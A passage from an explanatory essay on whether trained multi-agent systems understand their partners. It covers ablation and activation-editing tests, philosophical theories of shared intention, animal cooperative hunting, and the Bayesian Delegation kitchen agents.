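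In trained pairs, an agent near its port waited or stepped back if its partner was still far away. The partner's position also accounted for more of the variation in the agents' hidden activity than it had in an earlier phase, when each agent worked for its own reward.

The researchers then identified "hold" units, which were more active when an agent was near its port and its partner was far away, and "proceed" units, which were more active when both were close. Removing either group greatly reduced the number of successful trials. Removing random units had little effect, whether the researchers matched the number of units removed or the amount of activity lost.

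Without the proceed units, agents visited their ports 73% less often. They may have failed to respond to their partners, but these units also tracked the agent's own position, so removing them may have disrupted its movement more generally. Without the hold units, agents visited their ports about as often as before, but more often at the wrong time, as one would expect if they could no longer take account of a distant partner.

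Zhang, Phi and colleagues (2025), in *Inter-brain neural dynamics in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, disrupted the parts of agents' network activity that varied together with a partner's, and the agents took substantially fewer social actions. This shared activity may reflect many things about an interaction, so the result is harder to link to any particular fact about the partner.

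The hold units are good evidence that a network uses information about its partner, but this information is the partner's visible position. Each partner has only one port to go to at any time, so there is no choice of destination for the agent to infer.

### An edit that would test for goals

Cooperative navigation offers such a choice. Suppose B usually covers landmark 1 and A covers landmark 3, and a probe has weights $w_1$ and $w_3$ for these two destinations of B. With $v=w_3-w_1$, the smallest change to A's activity that makes the probe read "landmark 3" as strongly as desired is

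$$g'=g+\frac{d-v\cdot g}{\lVert v\rVert^2}\,v$$

where $d$ is the usual value of $v\cdot g$ when B really is heading for landmark 3. Choosing $d$ in this way keeps the edit close to natural activity. B itself carries on towards landmark 1, in full view of A. If A uses the edited information to choose its target, it should now tend to go to landmark 1 as well, although this lowers the team's reward. In a reactive policy the researcher has to repeat the edit at every step, because the network computes its activity afresh each time.

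A change in A's target would not be enough evidence by itself. When a team coordinates well, "B is going to landmark 3" and "A is going to landmark 1" are often true together, so the probe's weights may partly reflect A's own plan. In that case, the edit would steer A directly. To avoid this, the researcher can remove from $v$ any part that also affects a probe for A's own destination, then compare the edit's effect with that of random edits of the same size.

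For agents with memory, a researcher can instead copy the hidden state from one episode into another. Mon-Williams and colleagues suggest starting an agent with its memory from an earlier episode to see whether this helps it work with the same partner. A researcher could also save the agent's memory at two moments when the kitchen looks identical, one after working with a slow server and the other after working with a fast one, and then swap the two memories. If the swap changes the agent's assignments, they depend on the history stored in memory. The swap also transfers everything else the agent remembers, so a targeted edit would still be needed to show that the partner's speed is what matters.

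To test whether the information represents a goal, the researcher would fit the probe only on episodes in which B travels directly to its landmark, then apply it to episodes in which B takes a detour or passes close to another landmark. A probe that had learned B's position or direction would give the wrong destination. If the probe still identified the right destination, and the edit still redirected A, that would be much stronger evidence that A acts on a representation of where B intends to go.

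## Comparison with humans and other animals: what would count as cooperative understanding

An agent that acts on a representation of its teammate's goal is reading intentions, but a pickpocket also reads intentions when working out where a victim is heading. Many philosophers and psychologists think that acting together takes more than this, though they disagree about how much more. They developed their accounts with people in mind, but each implies behaviour that researchers can also look for in animals and trained agents.

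### Shared intentions

In 1992 the philosopher Michael Bratman described what he called shared cooperative activity. Hoffman (2003), in *A Reading of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Cooperative Activity*, lists its features as mutual responsiveness, commitment to the joint activity and commitment to mutual support. Two people who paint a house together in this sense adjust to each other as they work, both want to paint it together, and help each other if one has trouble.

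A year later Bratman set out conditions, quoted in *Joint Action and Development* (Butterfill, 2011), for the shared intention behind such an activity. Each painter intends that the two of them paint the house. Each also intends that they do so because both intend it, and in a way that lets their detailed plans fit together. All this is common knowledge between them. If one means to paint the house yellow and the other blue, they do not share an intention, because their plans don't fit.

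The painters therefore have intentions about each other's intentions. In cooperative navigation, agent A only has to infer B's intention to go to landmark 1.

Helping a partner in difficulty would be evidence of commitment to mutual support, but it is weak evidence in a team trained on a shared reward, because that reward reinforces helping. A cook receives the same reward whether it fetches an onion for a slow partner or for itself. Help with a problem that never came up in training, such as clearing a new obstacle out of a partner's way, would be stronger evidence.

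### A duty to tell

*Teamwork* (Cohen and Levesque, 1991) compares ordinary traffic with a convoy. Drivers in traffic coordinate by following signs and rules, but nobody would call them a team. *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) had already presented a formal theory of the difference. In its example, driver A leads driver B until B knows the way home. Both intend to do this, and each knows that the other does.

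Even so, the convoy can break up. If A realises that the route is wrong, these intentions do not stop A from speeding off and leaving B puzzled. A misunderstanding can also separate them. If B pulls over with engine trouble, A may conclude that B now knows the way, and drive on.

Levesque and colleagues' solution is a joint commitment. The partners mutually believe that they have not yet reached the goal and that both want to reach it. They also mutually believe that each will stay in one of three states:

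- still pursuing the goal;
- believing that they have reached it, and wanting to make this mutually known;
- believing that it is impossible, and wanting to make this mutually known.

This continues until they agree that they have reached the goal, that it is impossible, or that their reason for pursuing it no longer holds. A driver who privately discovers that the goal is impossible has to give it up, but is then committed to telling the other driver.

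The theory predicts that teams will communicate, but it doesn't require them to. Levesque and colleagues note that partners who are present together may be able to reach mutual belief without communicating. Agents without a message channel would have to rely on what their partners can see.

A researcher could test this in a simulated kitchen by blocking the serving window where only one cook can see it. A committed cook might carry the finished soup back into its partner's view instead of standing at the window while the partner keeps chopping. But it might do the same out of habit whenever it can't deliver something. The researcher should therefore include episodes in which the partner can already see the blocked window. If the cook brings the soup back only when its partner can't see the problem, it is more likely to be informing the partner.

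The philosopher Margaret Gilbert argues that people who walk somewhere together are entitled to rebuke each other for stopping without explanation. A trajectory could show that an agent protested, but not whether it was entitled to do so.

### Taking the other's part

Tomasello, Carpenter and colleagues (2005) argue in *Understanding and sharing intentions* that intention-reading alone does not explain human cooperation. They propose that people are also motivated to share goals and experiences, and can picture both roles in an activity at once, as if from above. Their criteria for cooperation, adapted from Bratman, are that partners respond to each other, that each has the goal of acting together, and that each understands both roles well enough to help with the other's or swap.

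One example is a child and an adult building a tower of blocks. The child may ignore the adult and just add blocks, take turns without sharing a goal, or share the goal of building the tower together. The tower could go up the same way in all three cases, so psychologists look at what happens when something interrupts the activity.

Tomasello and colleagues report that Ross and Lollis observed infants playing a game with an adult who stopped taking part. From about 9 months, infants tried to get the adult to rejoin, for example by handing over an object. From about 14 months, they sometimes also took the adult's turn. In another study, an adult held out a basket for the child to put a toy in, then gave the child the basket and kept the toy. Some 12-month-olds, and more 18-month-olds, held out the basket and looked at the adult expectantly.

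Tomasello and colleagues concede that the evidence for shared goals at 9 months is not fully compelling. A child who simply wants the game to continue might prompt the adult much as they would shake a toy that had stopped working.

Trained agents that share a network could swap roles without picturing both at once, because the same weights have learned every role. A better test would use an agent that has its own network and was trained in only one role. If it could take over its partner's role after watching the partner a few times, this would be closer to what the children did with the basket.

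A shared reward also differs from a shared goal in this sense. Tomasello and colleagues describe a child who is about to cut open a box when somebody else opens it. She will be pleased if she only wanted the box open, but not if she wanted to open it with her new scissors. A reward for delivered soup is like the goal of having the box open. Agents would receive the same reward if someone else had cooked the soup, so it gives them no reason to value making soup together, except as a way to get more soup.

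### Butterfill's less demanding account

Butterfill starts from the claim, common among developmental psychologists, that acting together helps children learn to understand minds. If so, children must be able to act together before they have most of that understanding, and Bratman's conditions are too strict for them.

Butterfill begins with cases that need almost no understanding of others. Some ants build traps and together sting and carve up a large insect. Each ant's behaviour is organised around an outcome that their combined efforts bring about. People can do this unknowingly too, as when Thomas pulls one end of a heavy boat without realising that Illaria is pushing the other. Butterfill calls such cases plural activities. A successful team trained on a shared reward usually engages in at least this kind of activity.

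A shared goal takes more. Butterfill gives four conditions that are together sufficient:

1. The agents' actions all aim at one outcome.
2. Each agent can identify the others without relying on what it knows about the goal.
3. Each expects the others to act towards the outcome.
4. Each expects the outcome to result from everyone's actions together.

Butterfill's account of joint action does not require an agent to represent intentions. The agent only has to expect actions directed at an outcome, and these expectations need not be beliefs. When agents coordinate their efforts by acting on these expectations, Butterfill counts the result as joint action. Agents can have such expectations and still fail to coordinate if one coerces another, or if both are desperate to do the job alone.

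Agents with a shared goal should choose methods that suit working together. A person loading a barrel onto a boat alone might put both arms around it and lift, but would hold it quite differently with a partner. Similarly, a cook working alone might carry an onion the long way round to the pot, but leave it on the counter when a partner can pass it on. A trained agent in the cook's role might leave the onion there just because its partner is nearby, so a researcher should also test it with a nearby partner that has stopped working. If onions pile up on the counter, the agent does not expect its partner to pass them on.

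*Shared Goals and Development* (2015), a reply to Butterfill, uses a counterexample to argue that these conditions do not guarantee the right choice of method. It therefore challenges the link between having these expectations and acting in a way that suits a partner.

### Chimpanzees and the best remaining position

The best-known dispute about role division in animals concerns chimpanzees in the Taï forest in Ivory Coast. The primatologist Christophe Boesch describes hunts in which some chimpanzees drive or chase a monkey while others block its escape or wait in ambush. He interprets these as complementary roles in a collaborative hunt. Tsutsui and colleagues note that researchers have often taken such hunting as a sign of advanced cognition, including aspects of theory of mind.

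Tomasello and colleagues accept that group hunting is the most complex cooperation seen in chimpanzees, but argue that each hunter "simply assesses the state of the chase at each moment" and does what is best for itself. Suppose a monkey has three ways out of a tree, and two hunters are already covering two of them. The third hunter goes to the remaining one. It may be filling a gap in a common plan, or it may be going where it is now most likely to catch the monkey, and the hunters' positions would be the same in both cases.

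Tomasello and colleagues support their reading with experimental evidence. In 2005 they knew of no published experiment in which chimpanzees had collaborated by playing different, complementary roles, and they mention several unpublished failures, including two of their own. The most complex cooperation seen in experiments was two animals pulling a heavy object side by side, with almost no communication. But chimpanzees that fail with unfamiliar apparatus may still collaborate in a hunt, which they have practised for years.

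Researchers in this dispute agree that chimpanzees can read goals to some extent. In one experiment, a person began giving a chimpanzee food through a hole and then either refused to hand it over or tried and failed. The chimpanzees gestured more and left sooner when the person was unwilling than when the person was unable. Tomasello and colleagues conclude that apes understand that others have goals and keep trying to reach them.

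A chimpanzee might infer where another hunter intends to go and use this only to take the best remaining position for itself. To show that hunters share a goal, a researcher would need evidence that they support each other's part in the hunt, for instance by getting a partner to rejoin after it quits. Even a sacrifice would be ambiguous evidence if the hunters share the meat, because a hunter that gives up a good catching position may eat more as a result.

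### Roles and turn-taking in fish

Some fish may take on different hunting roles without needing a plan for the group. In a 2018 study, Steinegger and colleagues examined goatfish, reef fish that also hunt in groups with different roles, and proposed that each fish follows simple rules based on its position relative to the prey. Tsutsui and colleagues see a resemblance between these fish and their simulated predators, whose internal activity also reflected distances to the prey.

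Goatfish also hunt with octopuses. According to *Multidimensional social influence drives leadership and composition-dependent success in octopus–fish hunting groups*, the goatfish explore and find prey, while the octopus mostly decides which of their finds to pursue and tries to make the catch. The animals' very different bodies and abilities may be enough to explain much of this division of labour, but two identical agents in the XOR game have no such differences to start from.

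Fish can also appear to take turns. In *No evidence that lionfish Pterois miles coordinate and reciprocate during hunts*, Sarhan and Bshary (2023) made prey accessible alternately at two corners. The two lionfish alternated to some extent because each tended to monopolise one corner. An observer who saw only the order of strikes might have mistaken this for fairness.

Other fish do something closer to recruiting a partner. A grouper may perform a headstand to attract a moray eel or an octopus to a crevice where prey is hiding, as *No evidence for conspecific recruitment for cooperative hunting in lionfish Pterois miles* describes. *Interspecific Communicative and Coordinated Hunting between Groupers and Giant Moray Eels* (Bshary, Hohner and colleagues, 2006), a field study of these hunts, lists signalling to start a hunt, different roles and food sharing among the behaviours researchers use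 to judge how much cognition a hunt involves. No single behaviour on such a list is decisive. The headstand, for example, looks much like an infant prompting an adult to rejoin a game, but a grouper could learn it just because it often leads to a meal.

### What a sufficient rule can explain

Tsutsui and colleagues' predators, which follow hand-written rules, show that a hunt can have a chaser and a blocker without theory of mind. This does not show that simple rules explain how chimpanzees hunt. As Tsutsui and colleagues point out, simple behaviour can come from complex processes and complex behaviour from simple ones. Likewise, if an agent that infers intentions divided a hunt successfully, this would not show that goatfish infer intentions.

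The simulation also doesn't show how an animal would acquire such rules. Each trained predator learned over a million episodes of up to 30 seconds, or as much as 347 days of non-stop hunting, and no chimpanzee hunts that many times. An animal might inherit part of the rule, or carry over what it learned in play and other activities, but the simulation didn't test either possibility. The simulated predators also received the position and velocity of everyone on an open field, whereas hunters in a forest often lose sight of each other.

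When nothing else is known about an animal, researchers have good reason to prefer the simplest explanation that fits and start with simple rules. That reason is weaker for chimpanzees, because the feeding experiments already suggest that they understand goals. An explanation that uses an ability the animal already has need not be more complex than one that adds a special rule for hunting. Experiments that change what one hunter does would be more informative than arguments about simplicity, but they are much harder to do in a forest than in a simulator.

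### An agent built to infer who is doing what

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Too many cooks*, built agents that explicitly infer what their partners are working on. The agents prepare dishes in a simulated kitchen, where they can see everything but can't exchange messages. The designers supply a list of subtasks, such as chopping the tomato, and the conditions for starting each one. The agents plan and draw inferences as they go, rather than training together like the policies in most of the earlier experiments.

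The method, Bayesian Delegation, considers every possible allocation of agents to the available subtasks, including those in which several agents work on the same one. After each step, the agent updates the probability of each allocation $m$ using the history $H$ of states and actions:

$$P(m\mid H)\propto P(m)\prod_t P(\mathbf{a}_t\mid s_t,m),\qquad P(\mathbf{a}_t\mid s_t,m)\propto\prod_i e^{\beta Q_{m(i)}(s_t,a^i_t)}$$

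Here $m(i)$ is the subtask that allocation $m$ gives to agent $i$, and $Q$ measures how useful the agent's action is for completing that subtask. The parameter $\beta$ sets how efficiently the method assumes the agents act. If $\beta$ is zero, the method treats their actions as random and learns nothing from them.

Suppose the tomato is on the left and the lettuce on the right, and cooks 1 and 2 could each be going to chop either. All four allocations start at 25%. Assume that a cook steps towards its own ingredient 80% of the time and the other way 20% of the time. Cook 1 now steps right and cook 2 steps left. If cook 1 is doing the lettuce and cook 2 the tomato, the probability of this pair of steps is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If both are doing the tomato, it is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Because the allocations started out equally likely and these four values add up to 1, they are also the new probabilities:

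| Allocation | At the start | After one step | After two such steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook 1 lettuce, cook 2 tomato | 25% | 64% | 88.6% |
| Both tomato | 25% | 16% | 5.5% |
| Both lettuce | 25% | 16% | 5.5% |
| Cook 1 tomato, cook 2 lettuce | 25% | 4% | 0.3% |

If cook 2 turned round and also went right on the second step, the top allocation would fall to 47% and tie with "both lettuce".

The real method starts with unequal probabilities, ruling out subtasks that nobody can begin yet and giving more weight to allocations that the cooks can complete quickly. It resets these starting probabilities when a subtask ends or a new one becomes available.

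Each agent then acts on the most probable allocation. If its partner has a different subtask, the agent predicts the partner's movements and plans around them. If they share a subtask, the agent plans for both and carries out its own part. This allows two cooks to pass food across a counter without agreeing to beforehand.

### How much the inference helped

Wang and colleagues tested their method, Bayesian Delegation, in nine combinations of kitchen and recipe, with a limit of 100 steps, and compared it with four simpler agents. The first starts with equal probabilities but still updates them. The second starts with the same probabilities as Bayesian Delegation but never updates them in response to what others do. The third never considers working on the same subtask as a partner. The fourth, the greedy agent, does whatever it can finish soonest. The table shows the average number of steps,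 so lower is better.

| Agent | Two of the same kind | Three of the same kind | Paired with other kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Delegation | 35.29 | 34.52 | 48.25 |
| Equal starting probabilities | 50.42 | 56.84 | 48.84 |
| Fixed beliefs | 37.58 | 41.34 | 50.00 |
| No joint subtasks | 71.57 | 67.21 | 62.49 |
| Greedy | 71.11 | 75.87 | 63.40 |

Bayesian Delegation had the best average in every column, but watching the partner accounts for only a small part of its lead when there are two cooks. Agents with fixed beliefs needed about two more steps, a gap not much larger than the standard errors of 1.40 and 1.60. Sensible starting probabilities made a much bigger difference, and an agent can compute those from the state of the kitchen without inferring anything from its partner's behaviour.

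With three cooks, updating saved almost seven steps, which is clearer evidence that it helped. Updating also helped when agents couldn't work out what to do from the starting probabilities alone. In one kitchen, a counter separated the cooks, so neither could make a salad alone, and they could combine the ingredients in three different orders. Agents with fixed beliefs often got stuck, one holding a plate and the other lettuce, because neither put its item down for the other to take.

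The last column is a modest test of working with unfamiliar partners, since they used different decision rules but the same list of subtasks. Each average also excludes partners of the agent's own type, so the agents didn't all face the same partners. With a greedy partner, Bayesian Delegation took 58.9 steps and the fixed-belief agent 63.3, a larger gap than the one between their averages.

Wang and colleagues also showed 45 people short scenes of two cooks and asked what each cook was doing. The probabilities from Bayesian Delegation matched people's judgements better than those from any of the simpler agents. This is evidence that the method infers what cooks are doing much as a human onlooker does. The participants only watched, so the study offers little evidence about how people decide what to do when they are the ones cooking.

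The agents represent everyone's subtasks, including their own, but they also can't tell when their own part of a joint subtask is finished, an ability that Tomasello and colleagues consider important. For example, a cook that has passed all the ingredients across the counter doesn't recognise that only its partner has work left to do, so it can't move on to the next job.

### The functional view of understanding

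A program using Bayesian Delegation can infer what a partner is doing and act on the inference. Whether this counts as understanding depends partly on whether an internal state qualifies as understanding because of what it does or because of the kind of state it is.

Bratman defines shared intention by its function, which is to coordinate people's actions and plans and give them a framework for bargaining over the details. The conditions about intentions describe one way to perform this function, and Bratman allows that there may be others. Someone could take the same approach to understanding a partner. On this view, an agent understands something about its partner if it infers a state from the partner's behaviour, uses that state to guide its own actions flexibly, and can do the same with new partners. It wouldn't matter whether the state came from evolution, a designer or training on a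 shared reward.

On this view, a Bayesian Delegation agent understands which subtask its partner is doing, if that subtask is on its list. The fixed-belief agent doesn't, although it was almost as fast in a team of two. The recurrent Overcooked agents that encoded their partners' abilities may also understand their partners, but only in how fast they work, not in what they are trying to do.

Butterfill's discussion helps explain why flexibility and new partners matter. People can often track others' intentions by using something simpler in their place, just as they can track what someone sees by following that person's line of sight. Colleagues who always have lunch at the same place and time can coordinate without thinking about each other's intentions. But when the aim is new, the circumstances are unusual or the partner is unfamiliar, people generally need to consider what the other person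 intends.

For a trained agent, "B is near landmark 1" may work as well as "B intends to go to landmark 1" until B walks past that landmark on the way to another. Understanding is a matter of degree, because the functional evidence that an agent represents B's goal is stronger the more such situations the agent can handle.

Critics may think this standard is too easy to meet. Tomasello and colleagues introduce their model of goal-directed action with a thermostat, because it has a target temperature, a way to change the room's temperature and a way to check the result. If only function counts, a thermostat seems to have a goal. A defender of the functional view can accept this and still deny that the thermostat understands other agents, since it infers nothing from their behaviour. Those who think understanding requires conscious experience will reject the functional view however well an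 agent performs, and no test of coordination can settle that disagreement.

Even on the functional view, understanding a partner's goal is different from being committed to a joint one. A Bayesian Delegation agent switches subtasks whenever another allocation becomes more probable. If it discovered that the dish was impossible to make, nothing in its design would lead it to let its partner know.
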